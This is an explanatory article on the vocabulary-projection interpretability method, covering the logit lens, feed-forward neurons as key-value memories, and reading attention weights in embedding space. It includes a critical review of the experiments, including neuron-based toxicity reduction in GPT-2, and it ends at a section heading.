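# Reading Transformer Weights as Words: Vocabulary Projection of Feed-Forward Layers and Attention

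## What does it mean to read a model's weights as words?

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Almost all current ones, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a neural network design that dates from 2017. A transformer's behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training sets automatically. People can't tell what these numbers do by looking at them, so interpretability research tries to work it out. Vocabulary projection, a method that takes relatively little computation, turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a score for every word or word piece the model can output. The highest-scoring words and word pieces serve as a rough description of the list. A blogger tried this on a model's intermediate results in 2020, and by 2022 researchers were applying it to the weights themselves.

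### The parts of a transformer

A transformer represents text as tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its embedding matrix has one vector (a list of numbers) per token, and in the largest GPT-2 each vector has 1,600 entries. The model looks up the vector for each input token, adds information about its position, and from then on carries one 1,600-number vector for each position in the text.

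That running vector is the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since the stream does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. Write h₀ for a token's embedding, and aₖ and fₖ for what the two halves of layer k add. After n layers the stream is just a sum:

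hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + f₁) + (a₂ + f₂) + … + (aₙ + fₙ)

No layer overwrites anything. If a layer is to remove what an earlier one put there, it has to add the negative.

The a terms come from attention layers, which move information between positions. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights for that position and the ones before it, takes a weighted mix of their vectors, and adds a transformed version to the stream. The f terms come from feed-forward layers, which process each position on its own.

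At the end, the model multiplies the final residual stream vector by the unembedding matrix, which also holds one vector per token. Each token's score, called its logit, is the dot product of its unembedding vector with that final vector, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers. If there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 1 to a token's logit always multiplies its odds against any other token by *e*, about 2.7.

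Models such as GPT-2 that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding are called "tied". The two uses still differ, because embedding represents the current token while unembedding is used to predict the next one. Elhage and colleagues warn against treating one as the inverse of the other, because a model with only these two matrices and no layers would learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

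### The logit lens

The unembedding matrix is there to decode the last vector. In August 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied it to the earlier ones too. With U for the unembedding matrix and norm for the rescaling that the model applies just before its final step, the method is one line:

logit lens(hₙ) = norm(hₙ) · U

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as a simplification of the model's real output, which is norm(hₙ + everything the later layers add) · U. The logit lens sets the later layers' contribution to zero, so it computes what the model would output if it stopped after layer n.

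nostalgebraist ran the 48-layer GPT-2 on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top token at every other layer. One stretch of the text reads "We train GPT-3, an aut", where the next token should be "oregressive", to make "autoregressive". At intermediate layers the top token was "oreceptor". That does complete an English word, just one from neuroscience, and later layers replaced it with the right answer. After "model with 175", an intermediate layer had "million" on top. The correct continuation was "billion", but GPT-2 itself ended on a comma, so the lens was tracking the model's own path to a wrong answer.

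The earliest layers generally produced nonsense, later layers produced tokens of roughly the right type, and layers after that produced better guesses, although some of these phases were sometimes missing. The model's final choice was often already near the top of the ranking by the middle layers.

In the post, nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because this is only one way of extracting information from the vectors. The lens reveals "some of what is going on, not all of it", and nostalgebraist expected the vectors to hold other information that token scores would miss. In one of the post's examples, the prompt explains that people who say "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter, then continues "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the word reaches the top of the token list only in the very last layers. The model must have kept the word somewhere in order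 to copy it, but for most of the network the token lists at that position gave little sign of it. Plots added later showed that the word did keep a strikingly high rank through the layers at its first occurrence in the prompt.

Nothing in the mathematics guarantees that this works. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer. It would lose no information, but the lens would return meaningless words. According to the post, two features of ordinary transformers discourage this. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so keeping the same coordinates is easier than changing them, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. These features make a shared coordinate system likely in a trained model, but how far it holds has to be tested. The lens fails on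 some other models, and later methods try to correct for changes in coordinates between layers. The 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents its "Jacobian lens" as a refinement of the 2020 method for this reason.

A commenter on the post pointed to a paper on BERT, an earlier Google model, that had already used essentially the same technique a few months before.

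### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The logit lens needs an input because it is applied to activations, the vectors a model computes while processing a particular text. To read the weights, which stay the same for every text, we have to look inside the feed-forward layer.

A feed-forward layer consists of two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function f between them. One can cut both matrices into matching slices, so that each hidden unit, or neuron, has a key vector k from the first matrix and a value vector v from the second. For an input x taken from the residual stream, and leaving out constant terms, the layer's output is

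FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m_d v_d, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

The dot product of the input with a neuron's key measures how well the two match. The function f then turns that number into the neuron's coefficient m. In the original transformer, f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron whose key does not match adds nothing. Otherwise, the neuron adds its value vector, scaled by m, to the stream. This scaled vector is the neuron's sub-update.

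The arrangement resembles a lookup table that compares a query with its keys and returns a blend of the matching entries. The inventors of the transformer pointed out this reading in 2017, according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), but nobody had checked what the entries of a trained model contain. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) did so in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, using a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer and 65,536 in all.

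The researchers studied the keys first. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they searched the training set for the 25 text openings that produced the largest coefficients. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these openings and found at least one for every neuron. A neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in layer 13 responded to text breaking off inside a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7". Layers 1 to 9 had mostly surface patterns, while shared topics or meanings became more common in layers 10 to 16.

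They used vocabulary projection for the values, multiplying each value vector by the model's output matrix and taking the top-scoring token. They then compared that token with the one that followed the text that triggered the neuron most strongly. If a neuron works like a memory of the form "after this pattern, expect that word", the two tokens should match. The tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose quickly from layer 11, to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random token.

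The 3.5% figure is thousands of times the chance rate, but chance here means drawing uniformly from some 270,000 tokens. A value vector that did nothing except rank "the" first would also far exceed that rate, because "the" alone makes up several percent of ordinary English text. The individual cases are more persuasive. Geva and colleagues took the 100 value vectors whose projections put the most probability on a single token, 97 of them from layers 11 to 16, and looked at the top 50 trigger texts for each. For 46 of the 100 vectors, at least one text continued with the predicted token. For one neuron in layer 15, the top token was "part", and 92% of its trigger texts continued that way, including "owing in large". For another, in layer 12, the top token was "jail", and only two of the 50 texts (4%) matched. So some upper-layer neurons do behave like stored next-word predictions, but the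 evidence doesn't show that most of them do.

Neurons also rarely act alone, so a single value vector shows only part of what a layer outputs. On a typical input, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active, which amounts to hundreds at once. In every layer, the top token of the combined output matched no individual neuron's top token in at least 68% of cases.

### From activations to weights

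What licenses projecting a single ingredient is that multiplication by a matrix distributes over addition. The residual stream is a sum, so its projection is the sum of the projections of its parts. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes this out for the final logit of a token w, with U[w] for that token's unembedding vector:

logit(w) = h₀ · U[w] + the sum over all layers of (aₖ · U[w] + fₖ · U[w])

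Every attention layer and every feed-forward layer thus has its own share of each token's score. But each f is itself a sum over neurons, so the same step works again one level down. A single neuron's share of the logit of w is

m (v · U[w])

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, build their method on this product. The coefficient m depends on the input and is the same for all tokens. They call the other factor, v · U[w], the static score, because it contains only weights. It differs from token to token. Suppose a neuron's static score for "coffee" is 2. On a text where its coefficient is 0.5, the neuron adds 1 to the logit of "coffee" and multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7 relative to any token whose static score is zero. On a text where the coefficient is 0, it does nothing. A positive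 coefficient multiplies all the static scores by the same amount, so "coffee" keeps the same place in the neuron's ranking of the vocabulary.

So the ranking can be computed without running the model. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, which makes 36,864 value vectors. One matrix multiplication per layer gives each vector a score for all 50,257 tokens. The 2022 work found recognizable concepts in many of these lists, and other researchers soon tried the same with key vectors and attention weights.

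The argument depends partly on the sign of the coefficient. With ReLU, the coefficient is never negative. But many newer models, including Llama 3, use gated feed-forward layers, where the coefficient is a product of two terms and can be negative. When it is, the neuron lowers the scores of the tokens at the top of its list and raises the scores of those at the bottom.

The normalization step before the unembedding is not linear, because its rescaling factor depends on the whole vector. This is fairly harmless, since for any one input the factor is a single number that scales all contributions equally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that one can fold the rest of the operation into the neighbouring weights.

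The last qualification matters most because the terms of the sum are not independent, even though the sum is exact. When a neuron in layer 3 adds its value vector to the stream, that vector reaches the unembedding and shifts the logits by exactly the amount in the formula. This is the neuron's direct effect. The neuron can also have an indirect effect, because every later layer takes the altered stream as input and may respond differently. The formula includes this indirect effect in the terms for other components. Vocabulary projection measures only the direct effect, which is the only effect a neuron in the last layer has but could be a small part of what a neuron near the bottom of the network does. In 2020, Geva and colleagues acknowledged that their projection "naïvely" assumed one shared space for all layers, and they suggested that lower layers might not share it.

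### When does a word list mean something?

Vocabulary projection produces a ranking of tokens for any vector of the right length, even one that is random or has nothing to do with output words. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models, token embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass other information to one another. If a neuron writes mainly into those other dimensions, the projection still gives a list of top thirty tokens, but the list depends on the small part of the neuron's vector that the unembedding picks up.

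People are also good at finding themes in lists of words. Geva and colleagues mixed random vectors into their 2022 study, and for GPT-2, annotators tied 16% of the random vectors' top tokens to some concept, compared with 37% for real value vectors. The gap between these figures is evidence that training put some of those concepts in the value vectors, but the 37% alone would not be.

If a vector's word list beats those from random vectors, the list has structure, but that doesn't show that the structure affects what the model does. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues say that decoding methods in general mainly show what someone can decode from a representation, and leave open whether the model uses it. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class vocabulary projection as correlational evidence for the same reason, and add that it depends on the vector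 sharing the output's coordinates.

Stronger evidence has to come from outside the word list, because a neuron may have a coherent list even if it neither activates on related texts nor affects the model's output as the list suggests. One can check whether the texts that activate a neuron relate to the words it supposedly promotes, as the 2020 study did. A better test is to change the neuron's activity and observe the effect. If a neuron's list is all coffee and tea, raising its coefficient should make the model write more about drinks, and switching the neuron off should make the model's predictions worse on texts where drinks come up.

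## What do feed-forward layers write into the prediction?

In their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues proposed that individual neurons in feed-forward layers build a prediction by promoting concepts. If so, people should recognize concepts in the token lists of single value vectors, and the neurons should work mainly by raising the scores of some tokens rather than lowering the scores of their rivals. The researchers tested both claims on WikiLM, the 16-layer Wikipedia model from their 2020 study, and GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 98,304 neurons. They then used their findings to make GPT-2 less toxic and to let WikiLM stop computing early.

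### What one neuron does to the probabilities

Suppose the model stopped at some layer and turned its residual stream x into probabilities. Leaving normalization aside, token w would get a probability proportional to exp(U[w] · x), where exp means 2.718… raised to the power in brackets. Now a neuron adds its sub-update mv to the stream:

exp(U[w] · (x + mv)) = exp(U[w] · x) × exp(m (v · U[w]))

Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, the neuron multiplies each token's existing weight by a factor that depends only on the coefficient m and the token's static score v · U[w]. Softmax then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

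In a toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens and vectors of two entries, the residual stream is (1, 1). This gives every token a logit of 2 and so a probability of one third. A neuron with value vector (1, −1) and coefficient 0.5 adds (0.5, −0.5) to the stream.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Static score | Score × 0.5 | Factor | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
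| tea | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| car | (0, 2) | −2 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| the | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The neuron did not change the logit of "the", but the token lost about a quarter of its probability because "tea" gained more weight than "car" lost. A positive score raises a token's odds against a token that scores zero, but does not always raise its probability, although Geva and colleagues say it does and Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) repeat this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. A token's probability rises only if its factor exceeds the average factor, weighted by the tokens' probabilities before the update. That average is 1.36 here, so a token would need a scaled score above about 0.31, and one scoring 0.2 would become less likely.

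A neuron's scores matter only relative to one another, and zero isn't a special value, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is why Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measures damage to a prediction by the gap between the top token and its nearest rival.

### Do people see concepts in the lists?

Graduate students in natural language processing examined the top 30 tokens of each of 160 value vectors from WikiLM and 120 from GPT-2, looking for patterns that covered at least four tokens. A pattern could be based on meaning, such as animals or names of Indian actors, or on form, such as plurals or words starting with "dis-".

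The appendix includes one filled-in sheet, for neuron 1,090 in layer 6 of WikiLM. The annotator tagged 24 of the 30 tokens as positions or directions, including "ahead", "rear", "anterior" and "northbound". Such a list is unlikely to be an accident. The sheet also shows how rough the procedure was. The annotator marked three tokens, "Name", "surname" and "name", as a second pattern, although the instructions asked for four. The annotator left "hind" blank, probably because the student annotators saw a short definition next to each WikiLM word, and the one for "hind" described a fish.

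Excluding patterns of stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of"), the students linked 55.1% of the WikiLM tokens to a concept, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. The figures for GPT-2 were lower, at 37% and 16%. In both models, the share for real vectors was more than twice the share for random ones, though most of the GPT-2 tokens fitted no concept. The difference between the models is harder to interpret because WikiLM's vocabulary consists of whole words, while GPT-2's includes fragments. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that their method may depend on how a model splits text into tokens.

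The students also read the token lists of whole layer outputs and tied only 19.7% of the WikiLM tokens and 11.8% of the GPT-2 tokens to a concept, fewer than for random vectors. Leaving out stopwords may explain some of this, because a layer output that mostly favored common words would count as having no concept. Geva and colleagues treat the low figures as a reason to study neurons one by one. That's fair, but the rest of the network receives only the combined output.

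### Promotion and elimination

To find out how the sub-updates affect predictions, the researchers used the logit lens to follow the top-ranked token from layer to layer. They looked at saturation events, where the model's final prediction reaches first place and stays there, and elimination events, where a feed-forward layer moves the top-ranked token out of first place. They analyzed 1,184 saturation events and 1,909 elimination events in WikiLM, and 1,579 and 1,996 in GPT-2.

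For each event they picked the ten "dominant" sub-updates, the ten longest vectors after scaling by the coefficient, and computed how much each one added to the token's logit. These are the averages for the highest and lowest of the ten:

| Model and event | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| WikiLM, token takes first place for good | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM, token loses first place | 0.5 | −0.5 |
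| GPT-2, token takes first place for good | 8.5 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, token loses first place | 4.0 | −3.6 |

Tokens that rose to the top got a strong push from at least one dominant sub-update. For tokens that fell, the upward and downward pushes were about equally strong, and the mean was close to zero. Ten randomly chosen sub-updates had far smaller scores in every case. Geva and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers work by promoting other tokens past the leading one, rather than by pushing the leading one down. In the worked example, "the" was overtaken in this way.

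The evidence would be stronger if each eliminated token's score had been compared with that of the token that replaced it, since a score near zero means little on its own.

Ten sub-updates also come from only 0.24% of a layer's neurons and typically make up about 5% of the summed length of all its sub-updates, though in some layers they exceed 10%. The other 95% could matter less than its size suggests, because summing lengths ignores how sub-updates cancel each other. Oskin measured this cancellation in a 12-layer model of the GPT-2 design, counting both neurons and the individual channels of attention heads as components. Accounting for 90% of the pushes on the predicted token took 23,971 components when signs were ignored, but only 53 when opposing pushes were allowed to cancel.

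But a long sub-update does not necessarily affect the token in question. Oskin also removed 64 components at a time and compared the drop in the predicted token's logit with the average change in all the other logits. The ratio was 2.7 when Oskin chose the components by how strongly they were active, a criterion close to Geva and colleagues', and 5.5 when Oskin chose them by their signed push on the token. The ten dominant sub-updates therefore probably include some that only disturb the whole distribution, and leave out shorter ones that do affect the token.

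The promotion pattern also breaks down near the output. Through most of the network, the dominant sub-updates on average raised the leading token's score or left it unchanged. In the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of WikiLM, some of them lowered it sharply. Geva and colleagues grouped the value vectors by direction and traced the extreme changes to a few groups, which held 1.7% of the vectors in GPT-2 and 1.1% in WikiLM. Some of these vectors were in the upper layers and promoted rare, unlikely tokens, while others were spread over all layers and promoted common words. They were mostly active when the input had three tokens or fewer, or when the next token was obvious, such as the period at the end of a sentence. The researchers suggested that the upper-layer vectors might pass on a prediction the model has already made, without changing which tokens rank highest.

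Later studies found a larger role for lowering token scores. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) examined how a neuron's static scores are distributed over the entire vocabulary. A "prediction neuron" has high scores for a small set of related tokens and scores near zero for everything else. One example raises the scores of numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A "suppression neuron" has strongly negative scores for a small set of related tokens, such as those containing an open parenthesis, and scores near zero for the rest. In five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in their random seed, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, and then suppression neurons abruptly became dominant at the very end. Five Pythia models, a family with a different design, gave largely the same result. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024)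 found the same pattern in 11 models, with prediction neurons peaking about 85% of the way through.

This is a problem for the annotation study as well as for the promotion claim. A suppression neuron's meaningful tokens are at the bottom of its ranking, but the students saw only the top 30 tokens, where such a neuron might look like noise.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, found a similar split without using the vocabulary, by comparing the direction each neuron detects with the direction it writes. In all 12 models they studied, neurons in the early and middle layers tended to strengthen what they detected, while those in later layers tended to remove it.

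In the GPT-2 models, suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress, so they don't seem to be there to rule tokens out. For example, a neuron that makes years less likely tends to activate just before a year. The researchers guess that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but uncertain, and keep the model from being too confident.

Oskin tested more directly why one token wins over another, using pairs of positions in six models. Both positions in a pair followed the same four tokens, but the model confidently predicted a different token at each. In at least 95% of pairs, the losing token still had a positive net push at the position where it lost, but the winning token's push was larger, by a median of three to five logits. Removing the eight components that most promoted the winning token changed the prediction in 30% to 72%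 of pairs, depending on the model. Removing the eight that most suppressed the losing token made it the prediction in only 8% to 26%, and the same removal would have helped any other token about as much.

The 2022 account holds up well for the choice between two candidate tokens, but it misses what the last layers do to whole classes of tokens, which seems to be mostly to adjust confidence.

### Stopping early

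If a model's prediction is already fixed, or saturated, at layer 10, running the remaining layers wastes computation. Geva and colleagues tried to detect saturation from the dominant sub-updates. They used WikiLM, where only 15% of examples needed every layer, compared with 34% in GPT-2. They sorted the value vectors into clusters and recorded which clusters the ten dominant sub-updates came from at each layer, separately for examples that had just saturated and for examples that would saturate later. Their rule stops the model on a new text once its active clusters look more like those of the first group than those of the second.

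The rule saved 20% of the computation, or 3.2 of the 16 layers, and the early answer matched the model's final one 94.1% of the time. Simple classifiers trained on the layer's vectors saved between 18.8% and 19.4%, with accuracies from 92.9% to 94.4%. The rule saved only 0.1 or 0.2 layers more than the classifiers, which is less than the variation between runs, so neither approach clearly saved more. The rule's accuracy varied less from run to run.

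The rule uses only information about which groups of neurons are active, so it would work equally well if every token list were gibberish. It does show that the dominant sub-updates carry information about whether a prediction has settled. Saturation itself may depend heavily on the architecture. According to *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024), transformers fix their first-ranked token first, then the second, and so on, even in untrained models. The paper also presents a newer early-exit method that achieves a better trade-off between speed and quality than existing methods.

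### Turning up harmless neurons

For the toxicity experiment, the researchers searched GPT-2's token lists for words such as "safe", "thank" and "peace" and chose ten value vectors by hand, which took less than five minutes. One vector's list had "thank", "thanks" and "apologies" near the top, and another's had "should", "MUST" and "ought". Not all the lists were this consistent. The one that began with "safe" also had "Compact" and "cart". All ten vectors came from the upper half of the network. The researchers then fixed the vectors' coefficients at 3, a fairly high value, regardless of the text.

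They had the model continue 1,225 prompts that tend to lead to extremely toxic text, and scored the 20-token continuations with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. One comparison method, self-debiasing, finds which words become more likely when the prompt is altered to encourage toxicity, and makes those words less likely. Another bans a list of words. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

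| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked neurons | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten automatically graded neurons | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | not reported |

The hand-picked neurons cut toxicity by 47%, more than either existing method, but they also damaged the model's general predictions the most. It is unclear whether they would still beat self-debiasing at equal perplexity.

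The automatically graded neurons are the most useful comparison for judging the word lists. The researchers drew them at random from the vectors whose top 30 tokens Perspective API rated as clearly non-toxic. A list about football or chemistry would pass that test, so these neurons are close to a control group. They barely helped, which suggests the subject of the hand-picked lists mattered. The control isn't perfect, because the hand-picked neurons also disturbed the model more, and that alone might have reduced the number of insults. Turning up ten neurons with equally coherent lists on a neutral subject until perplexity reached 25.3 would have settled whether the subject mattered.

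Lee and colleagues did the reverse in GPT-2 medium. They trained a classifier to recognize toxic text from the model's last layer, then looked for value vectors pointing in the same direction as the classifier's weights. One of these, in layer 19, had a token list of mostly swear words. Subtracting it from the residual stream at the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3. This is weaker evidence about the neuron than it looks, because subtracting a vector so close to the output almost automatically lowers the logits of the words on its list, even if the neuron is never active.

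Finding neurons that can change a behavior is also easier than finding the ones responsible for it. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to be less toxic with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, and attributed the improvement to lower activity in the toxic neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They selected neurons with a toxic word among their top ten tokens and set only those neurons to their activity levels after fine-tuning. In GPT-2 medium, 59 such neurons reproduced 19.7% of the drop in toxicity. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, between 3 and 14 such neurons reproduced 2% or less. Most of the reduction came from small shifts in activity across all the feed-forward neurons, and a search for offensive words in token lists would have missed nearly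 all of these neurons.

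## Can every weight in a transformer be read this way?

Value vectors are easy to project onto the vocabulary because neurons add them directly to the residual stream. But they make up only a third of the weights in a GPT-2 layer, and most of the others read from the stream instead of writing to it. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) argued that these weights can be read as words too, and that different models with the same vocabulary can be compared in one shared space.

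### From writing to reading

A feed-forward neuron's key vector k affects the output only through its dot product with the residual stream x, which sets the neuron's coefficient. The model never multiplies k by the unembedding matrix, so projecting k onto the vocabulary needs a separate justification.

Write E for GPT-2's table of token vectors, with one column per token. Since GPT-2 is tied, xE is the logit lens reading of x. Now take a matrix E′ that undoes E, meaning that E E′ = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Inserting E E′ into the dot product changes nothing:

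x · k = x (E E′) k = (xE) · (E′k)

The left side has two vectors of 1,024 numbers (in GPT-2 medium), and the right side has two lists of 50,257. The first list, xE, contains a score for every token, given the current stream. The second, E′k, contains the neuron's weight for each score. Dar and colleagues reasoned that if people can read xE as words, they should be able to read E′k as words too.

The same trick works for attention. To decide how much one position attends to another, a head turns the stream vector x at the current position into a "query" and the vector y at another position into a "key" (unrelated to a neuron's key vector), and takes their dot product. Two more matrices determine what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Elhage and colleagues had already merged these four matrices into two, the query-key matrix W_QK and the value-output matrix W_VO. With a raised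 T for swapping rows and columns, and leaving out normalization and constant terms:

attention score = x W_QK yᵀ = (xE) (E′ W_QK E′ᵀ) (yE)ᵀ

effect on the logits = (y W_VO) E = (yE) (E′ W_VO E)

The matrices in the middle have a row and a column for every token, so each has about 2.5 billion entries. A large entry in the first matrix means that a position representing one token attends strongly to a position representing another. A large entry in the second means that attending to one token makes the head promote another. The output side of W_VO writes to the residual stream, so only its input side depends on E′.

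Each table is also a sum of simpler ones, one for each of the head's internal dimensions. A head in GPT-2 medium has 64 of these dimensions, and each contributes one reading vector and one writing vector to W_VO, much like a neuron's key and value. Dar and colleagues also projected these vectors separately.

### Which inverse?

The argument has a gap, because many different matrices undo E, and they can give the same key vector different words. In the three-token model from the previous section, "tea" is (2, 0), "car" is (0, 2) and "the" is (1, 1). For the key vector (1, 0), the most common choice of E′, the pseudo-inverse, gives scores of 0.42 for "tea", −0.08 for "car" and 0.17 for "the". Another valid choice gives −0.58, −1.08 and 2.17. Both lists produce the correct dot product with every stream vector, but "tea" scores highest in the first and "the" in the second. The vectors for "tea"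 and "car" add up to twice the vector for "the", so lowering the scores of "tea" and "car" by 1 each and raising the score of "the" by 2 doesn't change the dot product. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and only 1,024 dimensions, so its scores can shift in far more ways.

Dar and colleagues used the transpose Eᵀ, which is E with its rows and columns swapped, rather than an exact inverse, even though Eᵀ only roughly undoes E. They reasoned that people read only the top few dozen of the 50,257 scores, so the best E′ is one whose top scores carry most of the information.

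They tested this by drawing 300 random vectors, projecting one member of each pair with E and the other with E′, and setting all but the top 1,000 scores in each list to zero. They then measured how well the shortened lists reproduced the original dot products, using a similarity measure where 1 is perfect. The transpose scored 0.83 and the pseudo-inverse 0.10.

When Dar and colleagues kept many more tokens, up to 30,000, the ranking reversed and the pseudo-inverse did better than the transpose. Some reversal has to happen, since only the pseudo-inverse is exact when every token is kept. In GPT-2 large, the pseudo-inverse behaved erratically but seemed better at most list lengths. Dar and colleagues still recommended the transpose for that model because it was more predictable.

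The transpose also has a simpler justification. Multiplying a key vector by E gives its dot product with every token's vector, so the list shows which tokens the neuron would respond to most if each token's vector were alone in the stream. This is a reasonable way to interpret a detector, but it supports a weaker claim than the one for value vectors, whose scores are exact contributions to the logits.

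| Weights | Exact form | Form used | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value vector v | vE | vE | The neuron promotes this token |
| Key vector k | kE′ᵀ | kE | The neuron responds to this token |
| Query-key matrix | E′ W_QK E′ᵀ | Eᵀ W_QK E | The first token attends to the second |
| Value-output matrix | E′ W_VO E | Eᵀ W_VO E | Attending to the first token promotes the second |

### Do the lists make sense?

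GPT-2 medium has 384 attention heads. Dar and colleagues picked a few by hand and printed the 50 highest-scoring token pairs for each. One value-output matrix in layer 16 links Indian places, such as "Chennai" and "Mumbai". In another, in layer 19, nearly every pair links a British spelling such as "realise" or "colour" to "Whilst". The query-key lists are generally messier, though one head in layer 17 pairs "legal" with "sentencing", "arbitration" and "lawyers".

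These examples show that some heads have readable tables, but not how many do. The researchers filtered some of the lists, removing pairs of identical tokens or tokens that never occur in a set of movie reviews. They didn't compare the lists with lists from random matrices, as the 2022 study of value vectors did.

In about 5% of feed-forward neurons, the key and the value shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens. Two random sets of 100 tokens would share fewer than one on average, so this much overlap is unlikely to be chance. In one of these neurons, both lists are about thoughts and memories, and in another both consist of months. Matching keys and values also overlapped more than shuffled pairs from the same layer. The method didn't necessarily fail on the other 95%, because a neuron that responds to "owing in large" and promotes "part" should have different lists.

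Another experiment compared the weights with the residual stream while GPT-2 medium processed 60 IMDB movie reviews. At each layer, the researchers measured how many of the stream's top 100 tokens were also in the top 100s of the most active weight vectors. The overlap was higher than with a stream vector drawn at random from elsewhere. This held for feed-forward keys and values and for the attention vectors that read and write content.

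This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. A key is active when it points in a similar direction to the stream, and almost any matrix gives similar scores to vectors that point in similar directions. Much of the overlap might remain even if E were replaced with random numbers. The vectors that write to the stream almost automatically show some overlap, because the layer has just added them to it.

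Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the top three layers of the smallest GPT-2 to classify IMDB reviews, subtracted the old weights from the new ones and projected the differences onto the vocabulary. They sampled four difference vectors for each type of weight in each layer and judged by eye whether the resulting words fitted the task. The words fitted for all 12 changes to feed-forward keys, with lists containing words like "amazing" and "wonderful" or "pointless" and "incompetent". They also fitted for many changes to the attention query, key and value weights, but for none of the 24 changes to feed-forward value vectors and attention output weights.

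The method failed on exactly the weights that write to the stream, where the case for projection is strongest. Dar and colleagues called this curious but did not pursue it. Training may explain part of the pattern. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes a reading vector by adding or subtracting multiples of the stream vectors it has just read. During fine-tuning on movie reviews, those stream vectors presumably already project to words about movies, so the changes to the reading vectors would too. This doesn't explain why the method failed on the writing weights. The new classifier's vector for "negative" projected to words such as "lame" and "useless", and one would expect the writing weights to shift along that direction.

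### Comparing two models

If all weights lie in a space defined by the vocabulary, the weights of independently trained models should be comparable. This can be tested without human judgments of word lists.

Dar and colleagues compared versions of BERT trained from different random starting points. Each version develops its own internal coordinates, so the fifth number in one model's vectors doesn't correspond to the fifth number in another's. The researchers projected the weights of two versions into vocabulary space, correlated every vector in one with every vector in the other, and averaged the strength of the correlations for each pair of layers. They then matched the layers one to one to maximize total similarity. Layers tended to match the layer with the same number in the other model for every type of weight tested, whereas the matches looked random without the projection.

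This is the best evidence in the paper for a shared vocabulary space, and it covers reading weights as well as writing weights. It even worked for BERT, although the theory doesn't account for the nonlinear step before BERT's output matrix. But the result is an average over whole layers, so it doesn't show that a particular neuron has a counterpart in the other model, or that its top 30 tokens describe it well.

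The other test joined two models without training the connection between them. The researchers took the residual stream from a layer of GPT-2 medium, projected it into vocabulary space, and used the pseudo-inverse of the smaller GPT-2's token matrix to convert it to that model's coordinates. They fed the result to the three layers they had fine-tuned on IMDB. In 3 of 11 runs with different random seeds, the combined model classified about 70% of reviews correctly when the residual stream came from an upper layer of GPT-2 medium, compared with 50% for guessing. The other eight runs were no better than chance.

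The three successes show that some information about sentiment can pass from one model to another through the vocabulary alone. If this common space held everything the later layers use, the transfer should have worked far more reliably, so the streams probably carry a good deal of information that this translation loses.

### Testing every head

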